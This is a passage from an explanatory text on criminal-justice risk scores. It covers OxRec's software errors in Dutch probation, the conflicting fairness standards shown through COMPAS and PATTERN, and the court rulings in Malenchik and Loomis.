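The published formula rates Pieter high risk, but the software rates him medium. His case is unusual. The wrong weight changes a prisoner's category from high to medium only if their risk without the drug problem is between about 34.6 and 36.0 percent, and from medium to low only in a similarly narrow band around 20 percent. It lowered the score of everyone with a drug problem, but usually by too little to change the category in the report.

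A lawyer with a few suitable clients could have told these errors apart. For a client who had served less than six months and had no drug problem, the lawyer's calculation would have matched the report exactly. For a similar client with a drug problem, the official figure would have been slightly too low, and using 0.512 in the calculation would have reproduced it. For a client who had never been in prison, the official figure would have been several points too high, and the prisoners' equation would have reproduced it. The lawyer could have done all this without the code, although the code and its history were needed to show when the errors began and that they affected everyone.

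### Swedish weights and Dutch defendants

Even if the software had been correct, it would have applied a formula fitted to one population to a rather different one. All of OxRec's weights come from data on people who had been in Swedish prisons. The Dutch organisations use the tool for prisoners, convicted people who were never imprisoned, and suspects who have not been convicted.

When Fazel and colleagues tested the tool on Dutch records from 2011 and 2012, it predicted far more reoffending than had occurred. Within two years of release, 59 percent of prisoners in Sweden had committed a new offence, compared with 44 percent in the Netherlands. The researchers corrected for this by choosing new values for S and m. Their plan also allowed them to re-estimate the individual weights, but they did not, because the new values had brought the overall predictions into line with actual reoffending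 and they aimed to test OxRec rather than build another tool.

The Inspectorate objected that the tool relies on Swedish data that are now 16 to 24 years old. Fazel told the news site NL Times that this was incorrect because his team had revised and adapted the model for the Dutch population (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026). The team did adapt the model, but only by changing two numbers in each equation. How much a drug problem counts compared with, say, unemployment is still based on Swedish prisoners. According to the 2019 paper, the new model assumes that individual characteristics have the same effects in the Swedish and Dutch populations, so the Inspectorate has the stronger case on this point.

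The tool also ranked people less well in the Netherlands. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than one who did not, fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68, according to the Inspectorate, though the 2019 paper gives the Swedish figure as 0.76. The researchers thought changed definitions might be partly responsible. The Dutch version defines 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after one's own children. For alcohol, the Dutch test relied on a note that the person drank a lot, while the Swedish data had a diagnosis.

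A weight measures the effect of a characteristic as the researchers originally defined it. If the Swedish weight for having a job reflects the effect of earning a wage, it may not suit someone who volunteers on Saturdays. Recalculation cannot detect this problem, because a challenger who follows the Dutch definitions will get the same figure as correctly working software, and that figure may still be a poor estimate. If the challenger uses the Swedish definitions instead, they may get a different figure and wrongly conclude that the software is faulty.

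The Dutch tool leaves out two characteristics used in the Swedish one. The first is migration background, which the probation organisations removed because scoring people by ethnicity would breach the Dutch constitution. Two remaining inputs, neighbourhood and income, also raise a discrimination problem. In the Swedish data, migrants were somewhat less likely to reoffend, so the original formula for general reoffending subtracts 0.1275 only from migrants' totals. The Dutch version subtracts 30.75 percent of that amount, the 0.0392 in the equation, from everyone's total, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners were migrants.

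The other missing characteristic is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch records did not include it, so the researchers treated everyone as not having it, and officers cannot enter it into the software. Because severe mental illness raises the predicted risk in the original tool, people who have it receive scores that are too low. It is less clear how far this affects scores other than those for violent reoffending, because the 2019 paper marks the characteristic as missing only from the violence equations.

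Giving everyone the same value for a missing characteristic is a normal way to test a formula on a whole population, where the errors roughly balance out. The inspectors point out that it causes errors when officers apply the formula to individuals. For example, everyone was scored as 30.75 percent a migrant, although each person either is a migrant or is not. The usual remedy is to estimate all the weights again without the missing characteristic, since each weight depends on which other characteristics are in the formula. The probation organisations could have done this with the records they had collected since 2018.

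Fazel's defence of the tool does not explain the two omissions. He told NL Times that the flawed predictions came from errors in the local software, in which the developers had no part. That is true of the swap, the six-month rule and the drug weight, but the treatment of migration and severe mental illness follows the equations that he and his colleagues published for Dutch use.

### How many scores were wrong

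To measure the effect of these errors, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated two risks for each. One was the risk the installed software would give. The other came from the published equations, using the correct weights and including the two missing characteristics.

| Result | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Category correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
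| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Predictions below the correct risk | 75% | 58% |
| Average size when too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average size when too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The largest errors exceeded 15 points for general reoffending and were about 5 points for violent reoffending. The errors for violent reoffending were smaller because its two Dutch equations are more alike, so swapping them changes the score less. If the bracket is zero, they give 21.9 percent for prisoners and 18.3 percent for non-prisoners.

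The Inspectorate also concluded that OxRec had never made a correct prediction in Dutch use. This is true only if the treatment of migration counts as an error. A person who had served less than six months and had no drug problem received exactly the figure that the published Dutch equation gives. That figure is wrong only when compared with a formula that also includes migration, which the organisations had good legal reasons to leave out. The fuller formula is also a debatable standard of correctness, because nobody could have tested it on the Dutch records, which contained neither of the missing characteristics.

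Fazel replied that the Inspectorate had overstated the effect. He and his colleagues had simulated 100,000 people and found that the predicted risk changed by only about 1 percent on average. He added that leaving out severe mental illness would matter little, since at most 3 percent of people in comparable groups have it.

The two simulations give different results because they measure different things. Appendix B of *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* explains that the inspectors used every combination of answers once, so common and rare combinations count equally. Half the people on the inspectors' list are women, compared with 6 percent of the released prisoners in the 2019 study. Half have a drug problem, compared with 30 percent of the real prisoners and 16 percent of the non-prisoners. Prison terms of two years or more appear as often as terms of less than six months. In the real sample,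 4 percent had served two years or more and 76 percent had served less than six months, and the swap did no harm for that 76 percent.

The list is a good way to find out what the software could do to someone, and it is sure to include the worst cases. But the 21 percent is a share of the combinations, not of the people. The state secretary's letter obscures this difference by saying that the software errors would have changed the category in about 21 percent of cases. It also attributes the whole figure to those errors, although the simulation also included the two missing characteristics.

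Fazel's average also has weaknesses. In his quoted reply, he does not explain how his team chose the 100,000 people, which kind of reoffending they predicted, or whether they let overestimates and underestimates cancel out. By the inspectors' figures, the average error for general reoffending is about 5 points without cancelling and about 2 points with it. For violent reoffending, it is just under 1 point even without cancelling. If Fazel's team simulated violent reoffending, which they originally designed OxRec to predict, the two sides may hardly disagree about the numbers.

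Serious errors for a minority can also go unnoticed when the average error is small. Dutch probation staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. If 3 percent of those assessments concerned people with severe mental illness, about 1,300 assessments a year left out a condition that the tool's developers had found to be important.

The simulations leave it uncertain whether the software mostly made people look safer or more dangerous. Press coverage stressed underestimates, which also dominate the inspectors' list, but the 2019 sample suggests a more even balance between underestimates and overestimates. The swap would have raised the scores of non-prisoners, who made up about 41 percent of the sample, and lowered those of prisoners who had served six months or more, who made up about 13 percent. It would not have affected the other 45 percent, who were prisoners who had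 served less than six months. The swap would therefore have raised about three times as many scores as it lowered. The wrong drug weight lowered scores, as did the treatment of migration for most people, but usually by less. The sample dates from 2011 and 2012, and the people assessed since 2018 may have been different.

The probation organisations could settle most of this by running the answers they have stored since 2018 through the correct equations. That would show how many real people received the wrong category, and who they are. The state secretary wrote in a letter that it is impossible to establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement. That is a fair point about the advice, but the organisations can recalculate the scores at any time.

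### Why nobody noticed for seven years

Although the formula was public, the errors lasted a long time, partly because the probation organisations did not check their own software properly. The Inspectorate found too few software tests to catch such errors and no person or committee in charge of the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations. The organisations could have invented a dozen people, calculated their scores by hand and compared the results with the software's. If the dozen had included a non-prisoner and someone who had served a year, this simple test would have revealed the swap.

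Probation officers were not in a position to notice either, because they saw the percentages but not the weights and could not tell which answers had contributed most to a score. A government answer to parliamentary questions, published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2020), had called the tool transparent and clear to the probation worker. But it was transparent only to someone who looked up the papers and worked through the equations, which a busy officer is unlikely to do.

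The same officers use three points cards for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The cards show how many points each answer adds, and the inspectors found no errors in how the software calculated each card. Four tools are too few to prove that points cards are installed more reliably, but an officer who knows from the manual that an answer is worth one point can see if the screen shows two. However, the software did not calculate the combined result that the manuals require when officers use more than one card.

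Officers would not have discovered the errors through experience, because they often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend. Their training also discouraged them from trusting their own doubts. A training podcast told them that their judgement without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. It suggested that officers who disagreed with a category could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of the next category, and adjust their own judgement accordingly. Pieter's score was 1.7 points too low, which could matter under this advice. Officers' final judgements agreed with OxRec's in 78 percent of assessments, though it is impossible to know how often they would have agreed without seeing its score.

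The inspectors found 97 published court judgments that referred to OxRec's estimates, all for general reoffending. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so the true number is probably higher. Most of the 97 gave only the risk category, such as medium, which leaves a reader almost nothing to compare with the formula. A few also gave the percentage.

Defendants and their lawyers had the best opportunity to check the scores, since they knew the answers and the reports contained the percentages. But they had no reason to report an error that helped them. If Pieter's lawyer had found that his 48.8 percent should have been 50.5, telling the court would have made her client look more dangerous. She would sensibly have kept quiet, and the next person's report would have contained the same error. Relying on defendants to find errors therefore tends to correct scores that are too high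 and leave those that are too low. Prosecutors have the opposite incentive and received the same reports, but they had asked the probation organisations for advice and had little reason to suspect the arithmetic.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the swap raised the scores of non-prisoners. A suspect whose risk rose from 28 to 35 percent, and from the low to the medium category, had good reason to object. Neither the Inspectorate's report nor the state secretary's letter mentions a defence lawyer who recalculated or contested a score. A lawyer may still have done so, because the inspectors counted references to OxRec in judgments and did not study the parties' arguments. But if a lawyer had recalculated a non-prisoner's score and pressed the objection, the swap would probably not have lasted until 2025.

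A lawyer might not try to recalculate the score because it would mean finding an appendix to a Swedish study, combining it with a table in a Dutch one and working with exponents. The score is also only one item in a report that covers housing, debts, relationships and attitudes. Few people expect a government computer to make an arithmetic error, and a lawyer who did not already suspect one would see little to gain from checking.

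In 2020 one outside critic, the law professor Gijs van Dijck, published an article arguing that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. He could make that argument from the published list of characteristics, but no one could have found the software errors that way, because the published formula was correct. To find them, a researcher would also have needed a set of completed assessments, which were in the files of individual defendants.

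## Testing whether the formula predicts well and treats groups fairly

A risk score can follow its published formula exactly and still predict a person's behaviour poorly. To check whether people with a given score reoffend as often as the tool predicts, someone has to compare their scores with records of what they did afterwards. Anyone who disputes a tool's validity therefore needs data on scores and later behaviour, as well as the formula's weights.

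| Test | What it measures | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Whether people who reoffend tend to score higher than people who do not | Scores and later outcomes for the same people |
| Calibration | Whether predicted rates match actual rates | The same, with enough people at each level of risk |
| Local validation | Whether the results hold where officials use the tool | Recent scores and outcomes from that place |
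| Error rates by group | Which groups the mistakes fall on | The same, plus each person's ethnicity, sex or other characteristic |
| Choice of cut-offs | How many people each possible boundary would catch, rightly and wrongly | Exact scores and outcomes, since categories alone are too coarse |

Even good records leave out people who stayed in prison. No agency records every offence, so most tests count arrests or convictions instead. PATTERN, the federal prison tool, has a formula for general reoffending, defined as any new arrest (except for minor traffic offences) or a return to federal custody. Because the formula counts arrests, it partly predicts what the police will do.

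### Ranking and calibration

Researchers calculate an AUC by pairing each person who reoffended with each person who did not. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the person who reoffended had the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three people who reoffended scored 7, 5 and 4, and three who did not scored 5, 3 and 2. Of the nine pairs, seven are in the right order, one is a tie and one is in the wrong order. The AUC is 7.5 divided by 9, or 0.83.

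The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. For general reoffending by men within three years, the AUC was 0.775, which means that when a man who reoffended was paired with one who did not, the tool put more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. The institute calls any AUC of at least 0.714 strong, but a tool with that rating can misplace more than a quarter of pairs, so a challenger should look at the number.

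AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a programmer halved every predicted probability, the AUC would stay the same, but the tool would underestimate everyone's risk. Researchers can detect this fault by checking calibration, which means grouping people by predicted risk and comparing each group's prediction with the share who reoffended. OxRec failed this test when its developers first tried the Swedish version on Dutch records, so they adjusted the equations.

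### Testing in the right population

A tool can lose accuracy when it moves to another country, as the fall in OxRec's AUC showed. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reported that, of the three points cards Dutch probation officers use for sexual offences, only Static-99R had been validated on Dutch offenders, with data from 1995 to 2002. Nobody had validated the other two, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, in the Netherlands. The issue in *Ewert v. Canada* was a similar lack of evidence about Indigenous prisoners.

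A score also has to be tested on people facing the decision it will be used for. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that officials in Broward County, Florida, decided who should stay in jail before trial using a COMPAS score designed for parole. Good results among people on parole would not show that the score works for people awaiting trial, who may differ in age, criminal record and how long they are tracked.

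Tests can also miss people within the same prison system. The PATTERN study left out 2,424 people, mostly because they had entered prison before September 2006 and lacked an assessment on the form that supplies many of the tool's inputs. Prisoners who have been inside since before then still receive scores, but researchers have hardly tested the tool on them. Long-serving prisoners are also older on average, and age strongly affects the score.

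### Why two standards of fairness conflict

A false positive is a person whom the tool marks as high risk but who does not reoffend. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who do not reoffend. Many people would call a tool fair if this rate were the same for every ethnic group. Many would also call it fair if a high-risk rating meant the same thing for every group, so that the same share of people with that rating reoffended. A tool usually cannot meet both standards, as an invented example shows.

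| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Marked high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Marked, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Marked, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of those marked who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders who are marked | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

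People with a high rating reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool gives a high rating to the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high rating in group A as in the other group. A larger share of group A reoffends, so the tool gives more people there a high rating, and its mistaken high ratings are spread among fewer people who do not reoffend.

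The general relation is:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × s

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of marked people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the tool marks. If two groups have the same v and s but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or finds no reoffenders. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

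Officials could cut group A's false positive rate to 17 percent while keeping the share of marked people who reoffend at 60 percent. But the tool would then mark only about 129 of group A's 500 reoffenders, or 26 percent, compared with 60 percent in group B. Victims of the reoffenders it missed would have reason to object, and many of those victims might belong to group A.

The choice between the standards depends partly on whose position you take. A judge needs "high risk" to mean the same for each defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares more about the chance of being rated high risk anyway. The choice also depends on how far you trust the reoffending rates. If police arrest people in group A more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 50 and 30 percent comes from policing. A tool can then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how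 often group A commits crimes.

### Cut-offs and category names

Raising a cut-off reduces the number of false positives but leaves more reoffenders below it. Data can show how many errors of each kind a given cut-off would produce, but a category name such as "high" can make the choice of cut-off look like a finding.

A Static-99R score of 6 or more is traditionally labelled high. In the developers' standard samples, about 20 percent of men with a score of 6 were caught for a new sexual offence within five years. That rate may well be high compared with that of other men convicted of sexual offences, but it is far below 50 percent, so a judge would be wrong to read "high" as "more likely than not".

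PATTERN's "high" label covers very different risks. The tool has four formulas, which separately predict general and violent reoffending for men and for women. Within three years, 78 percent of men in the high category for general reoffending had reoffended. For violent reoffending, the figure was 39 percent of men and 21 percent of women, though only 56 women were in that category. A prisoner's overall category is the higher of the general and violent ones, according to the score sheets on the website of NACDL, the American defence lawyers' association. A man rated low for general reoffending can therefore be high risk overall because he is in the high category for violence, even though most men in that category are not arrested for violence within three years. Anyone challenging a score should ask what percentage the label stands for, over what period, and for which offences.

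### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for about 10,000 people in Broward County and compared them with later criminal records. In a sample of 7,214 defendants, 45 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk rating, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who reoffended, white defendants were more likely than black defendants to have received a low-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people.

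*Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) reports that Northpointe did not dispute these error rates. The company replied that ProPublica had ignored the difference in reoffending rates between black and white defendants, and that a high score meant a similar probability of reoffending for both groups. COMPAS predicted correctly for about 62 percent of each group. ProPublica and Northpointe were each using one of the two standards from the worked example, and both described the data correctly.

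The conflict between the standards does not make Northpointe's the right one. Humerick prefers to equalise the error rates, and suggests taking race into account openly, as American universities did in affirmative action. He also reports an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. This result raises the question of whether the tool's accuracy justifies its errors, which neither standard covers.

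ProPublica could calculate the error rates from scores and outcomes alone, without the formula. But to explain why the groups' scores differed, it had to make assumptions about how COMPAS works. Rudin, Wang and Coker argued that it was wrong to assume the score changes with age in a straight line. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the violence score in which age is multiplied by a fixed weight, so every extra year should lower the score by the same amount. The Florida data suggested a curve instead. If one racial group is younger than another, an analyst who assumes a straight line can mistake the part of age's effect that the line misses for an effect of race.

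Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe that the guide's description was "clearly informal", and that explaining technically how the model transforms its inputs was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues responded that the description was an equation, and that a reporter could easily make the mistake that they themselves were accused of. Northpointe's answer is plausible, since guides do simplify, but it supports the complaint about secrecy. If the published equation is not the real one, outsiders cannot tell which features of the scores come from age. This dispute does not affect the 45 and 23 percent figures, which involve no assumption about age.

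Northpointe also said that every agency using its tools already had full access to the inputs and the scoring process, but Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the people being scored did not. They reported that Northpointe described COMPAS as a logistic regression, the kind of formula used earlier for Martin, with a small number of transformed inputs. The violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 variables that staff collect. Rudin and colleagues welcomed signs that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

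Researchers have also found faults in how COMPAS treats age and sex. *Algorithms and Recidivism* (Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study by Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin that partly reconstructed the violence score. Age explained more of the variation than any other factor, and younger defendants had nearly twice the scores of older ones, which fits the prisoners' complaint in *Flores* that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against people. The review also cites Melissa Hamilton's finding that COMPAS puts too many women in high-risk groups.

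### PATTERN and its published points

The Justice Department publishes PATTERN's points, so a federal prisoner can calculate his own score, which a COMPAS defendant cannot do. The current version has up to fifteen items. In the men's general formula, a prisoner aged 26 to 29 gets 28 points for age, and one aged 30 to 40 gets 21. A total of 6 to 39 is low risk and 40 to 54 is medium. A man with 40 points who completes his first programme loses three points and moves from medium to low. If his violence rating is also low, he can earn up to fifteen days of credit a month instead of ten.

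The points came from a regression in which the developers numbered the six age bands from 0 to 5 and estimated one weight for the item, so the points change by seven from each band to the next. Anyone can see this choice and ask whether the risk really falls by equal steps. Rudin, Wang and Coker had to reconstruct COMPAS before they could raise the same question about it.

#### Errors in the first version used

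The Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020. Later that year, two consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, examined the developers' data and code. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that they found three items with the wrong point values. In the women's violence formula, for instance, criminal history was worth up to 20 points instead of 10. One of the men's cut-offs was also wrong, so the minimum-risk category covered scores below 11 instead of below 9.

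These mistakes were in the published tables, and the bureau had to correct its own forms as well. A prisoner who recalculated his score from the tables could therefore have matched the official result and missed the error, because recalculation only exposes differences between the formula and the software.

More serious mistakes had affected the weights. The developers had used people's age at release, although prison staff enter their age at assessment. They had counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day of work in the federal prison factories as a separate work programme. When the consultants corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of 60 weights changed. About 11 percent of men and 10 percent of women moved to a different category. Among men, 2,337 went from low to medium or high, and 2,793 went from medium to low. WXXI News' *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk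 federal prisoners* (2022) put the total number of people in the wrong category at about 14,000.

The department first corrected the misprints, then adopted a rebuilt version, 1.3, in 2022. Only people with the underlying data could find the worst errors, so publishing the points had not been enough to reveal them.

#### Results by ethnic group

The 2024 study prints the number of people in each category, by ethnic group, who did and did not reoffend. Outsiders can use these counts to check its results. For men and general reoffending within three years, they give the following rates:

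| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, all categories | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% |
| Reoffended, minimum risk | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Reoffended, low risk | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Reoffended, medium risk | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| Reoffended, high risk | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |
| Reoffended, medium and high together | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% |
| False positive rate (medium or high) | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% |

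In every group, people in higher risk categories reoffended more often, but reoffending rates within the same category differed between groups. Native American men with a low rating reoffended about as often as black men with a medium one. With the same score, black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely.

The National Institute of Justice is right that no tool can meet every standard of fairness when reoffending rates differ, but this explains only part of the gap between black and white men. If PATTERN had the same v and s for black men as for white men, the formula above would give black men a false positive rate of about 25 percent. Their actual rate is 41 percent. PATTERN does worse for black men on both standards, because more of those who do not reoffend get a medium or high rating, and a medium or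 high rating is less often correct for black men. It also ranks black men less accurately, with an AUC of 0.753 compared with 0.799 for white men, so new cut-offs alone might not make both figures equal for the two groups.

The results for women are even harder to explain by different reoffending rates. Black women reoffended less often than white women (27 percent compared with 34 percent), but slightly more of them were rated medium or high risk. Their false positive rate was 13 percent, compared with 11 percent for white women.

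The men's violence formula errs in the other direction. Among men with the same score, black men were about 5 percentage points more likely than white men to be arrested for a violent offence. Of those rated medium or high, 36 percent of black men and 27 percent of white men were arrested for such an offence. Yet of those not arrested for one, 47 percent of black men and 29 percent of white men had been rated medium or high. The two standards lead to opposite conclusions about which group is treated worse, as they did for COMPAS. Lowering black men's scores on both formulas would correct the other formula but make this one less accurate.

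#### New cut-offs and an odd label

In April 2022 the Justice Department changed the cut-offs for general reoffending but kept those for violence, citing public safety. It estimated that 36 percent more black men and 26 percent more Hispanic men might qualify as minimum or low risk, according to NPR's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released* (2022). The increases for women were smaller. Changing a cut-off can move people with scores near it into a lower risk category, but it does not change what any score means, so scores continued to overstate black men's general risk compared with white men's.

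The department has looked for other remedies. In 2023 the bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on reconviction records, which policing might affect less than it affects arrest records. Independent testing remains scarce. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) reports what the department's library calls the first external validation of PATTERN, but Labrecque and Hester were consultants to the department.

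The tests so far also cover people who left prison before PATTERN was in use, and researchers calculated their scores from old files. The next annual study was to include the first prisoners whom staff had scored before release. In January 2026, the latest PATTERN study on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page was still the one from August 2024, although the law requires a review every year.

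The department's 2025 inventory of artificial intelligence describes PATTERN as "agentic AI", a term for software that plans and carries out tasks with some independence. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* counts it as one of four such systems and gives its starting date as July 2025. Neither the label nor the date fits PATTERN, a points card that the bureau has used since January 2020. In January 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, still described it as version 1.3. The inventory is most likely wrong, though the department could have added software around the card without explaining it. A prisoner who relied on the label might request an AI agent's code instead of the table of points he needed.

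### What a group rate says about one person

If 55 percent of black men with a medium rating reoffend, a parole official can reasonably expect about 55 of the next 100 such men to reoffend, provided that conditions stay similar. The figure does not identify which 55. Nor does it measure a fixed tendency in each man, because everyone belongs to many groups with different rates. Of all men with a medium rating, 59 percent reoffended, and of men whose general risk category had fallen during their sentence, 36 percent did. The records cannot give a single true percentage for a man who fits all three descriptions, although a model using more relevant facts might give a better estimate.

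Eleven of the works that Scaria and colleagues reviewed object to judging a person by data about others, and some call it simply unfair. The objection is strong when the score is used to set a punishment, because people should be punished for what they did. It is weaker when an official has to predict behaviour, because a judge who relies on experience also generalises from earlier defendants, usually from fewer of them than the score does and without a record of the outcomes.

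False positive rates are especially easy to misapply to individuals. PATTERN's rate for black men is 41 percent, meaning that 41 percent of the black men who did not reoffend had been rated medium or high risk. This is not the chance that a black prisoner's medium or high rating is wrong. Nobody at a hearing knows whether he will reoffend, so the more relevant figure for him is the share of black men with such a rating who did not reoffend, which was 34 percent. The 41 percent is better evidence in a challenge to the tool or its cut-offs.

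Some groups are too small to support either kind of claim. The study included 96 Asian women, and only one was arrested for a violent offence, so the AUC of 0.716 for their violence scores depends entirely on how her score ranked against those of the other 95.

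## Challenging a score in court

Every risk tool makes mistakes, so a litigant who proves only that a tool is imperfect will probably lose. The litigant must connect the fault to a legal right and usually also show that the fault mattered to the decision. Validation studies can support such a case, but they describe groups, while a court has to decide whether an official treated one person unlawfully.

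| Ground | What the litigant argues | Evidence needed | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | An entry is false, or the tool predicts too poorly to be relied on | The person's records and the completed form; validation studies | A corrected score and a new decision |
| No chance to answer | The official used material that the person could not see or dispute | Proof of what the official had and the person did not | Disclosure and a new hearing |
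| No individual treatment | The official let the score settle the matter and ignored the person's own circumstances | The official's stated reasons, or the rule the official followed | A new decision with reasons beyond the score |
| Discrimination | The tool uses a forbidden characteristic or treats a group worse | Inputs, weights and results by group; often also proof of what officials intended | An end to the use, or a change to the tool |
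| Unlawful adoption | No law allows the tool in such decisions, or the agency skipped a legal duty | The statute and the agency's own files | A declaration that the agency broke the law, or an order to stop |

A single court record may be enough to prove that an entry is false. A discrimination claim may require the formula, the outcomes of thousands of people and the agency's internal correspondence. Someone who argues that the agency adopted the score unlawfully may not need the formula, which helps when its owner keeps it secret.

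### *Malenchik* and the limits on using a score

Anthony Malenchik, a 20-year-old in Indiana, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted that he was a habitual offender. The judge received a probation report showing that he had scored 41 on the LSI-R questionnaire, which put him in the "High Risk/Needs" category. His answers on another questionnaire, the SASSI, indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The judge mentioned both results twice at the hearing and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

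In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld Malenchik's sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. Judges may not treat a score as an aggravating circumstance, which would justify a longer sentence, or as a mitigating one, and they may not use it to set the total length. They may use it to decide whether to suspend part of the sentence, what conditions to attach to probation and what treatment to order.

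The court based this limit partly on the LSI-R's manual, which warns that the questionnaire "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". The justices also noted that many of the answers are opinions. A probation officer rates matters such as a person's attitudes and use of free time, and a judge who has heard the evidence might rate them differently.

The limit also applies to low scores. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) reports that the court dealt on the same day with a defendant convicted of child molesting, who complained that the trial judge had not treated a relatively low LSI-R score as mitigating. Under *Malenchik*, the judge had no duty to do so.

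The rule restrains judges less than it seems to, because suspending part of a sentence changes how long a person spends in prison. If a judge suspends two years of a six-year sentence instead of four because of a high score, the defendant faces four years in prison instead of two, although the sentence is still six years.

Malenchik also disputed the LSI-R's scientific reliability. Indiana's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so the score did not have to meet the trial standard for expert evidence. Defendants still have a constitutional right to a sentence based on reliable information, but the court found the published research good enough. It cited one contrary study, from Pennsylvania, without discussing it.

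He also objected that the LSI-R counts family troubles and poverty against people. The court replied that Indiana law already requires pre-sentence reports to describe a defendant's family and economic situation. That answers the claim that a judge should never hear about such things, but it doesn't justify how much a particular tool adds to a score for them.

Defence lawyers did not receive the scoring sheets before the hearing. The court thought this acceptable because the defendant got the report containing the results, and could bring contrary evidence or question how the officer had carried out the assessment. But without the sheet, a lawyer questioning the officer's work would not know which answers made up the score of 41.

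### *Loomis* and the secret weights

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them.

The pre-sentence report included COMPAS charts that rated Loomis a high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence".

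The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk tools. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because the formula was secret and he could not check its accuracy, the score described a group rather than him, and it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

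#### Why checking his answers was enough

Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge imposed a death sentence partly because of a report the defence had not seen in full. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated due process, and a Wisconsin appeal court later applied the same principle to lesser sentences. Loomis said the COMPAS weights were like the hidden part of that report.

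The Wisconsin justices disagreed because Loomis and the judge had received the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions with his answers, including twelve previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could check these against his record and argue that other facts about him showed the scores were wrong.

Loomis could correct the answers, as the court said, but the judge had also seen his high-risk rating, which depended on the weights as well. Like Glenn Rodríguez in New York, Loomis could have proved that an answer was false but could not have shown whether it changed his rating. He also could not check whether the software had calculated his score correctly.

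Later accounts sometimes misreport the Loomis ruling. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes that defendants cannot contest the algorithm's inputs, although the Wisconsin court upheld the use of COMPAS partly because Loomis could. Stewart quotes the court as calling the tool's opacity "a significant problem", but those words come from a separate opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who was describing the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS.

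Stewart proposes a right to have the tool run again with different answers to see whether the result changes. This would have helped Loomis without disclosing the weights. The tool's owners would have some reason to resist, because anyone who can change one answer at a time and see the exact probability can work out the weights of a regression formula. Results on COMPAS's ten-point scale would reveal less, and a court could limit the number of reruns.

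#### Accuracy, group data and sex

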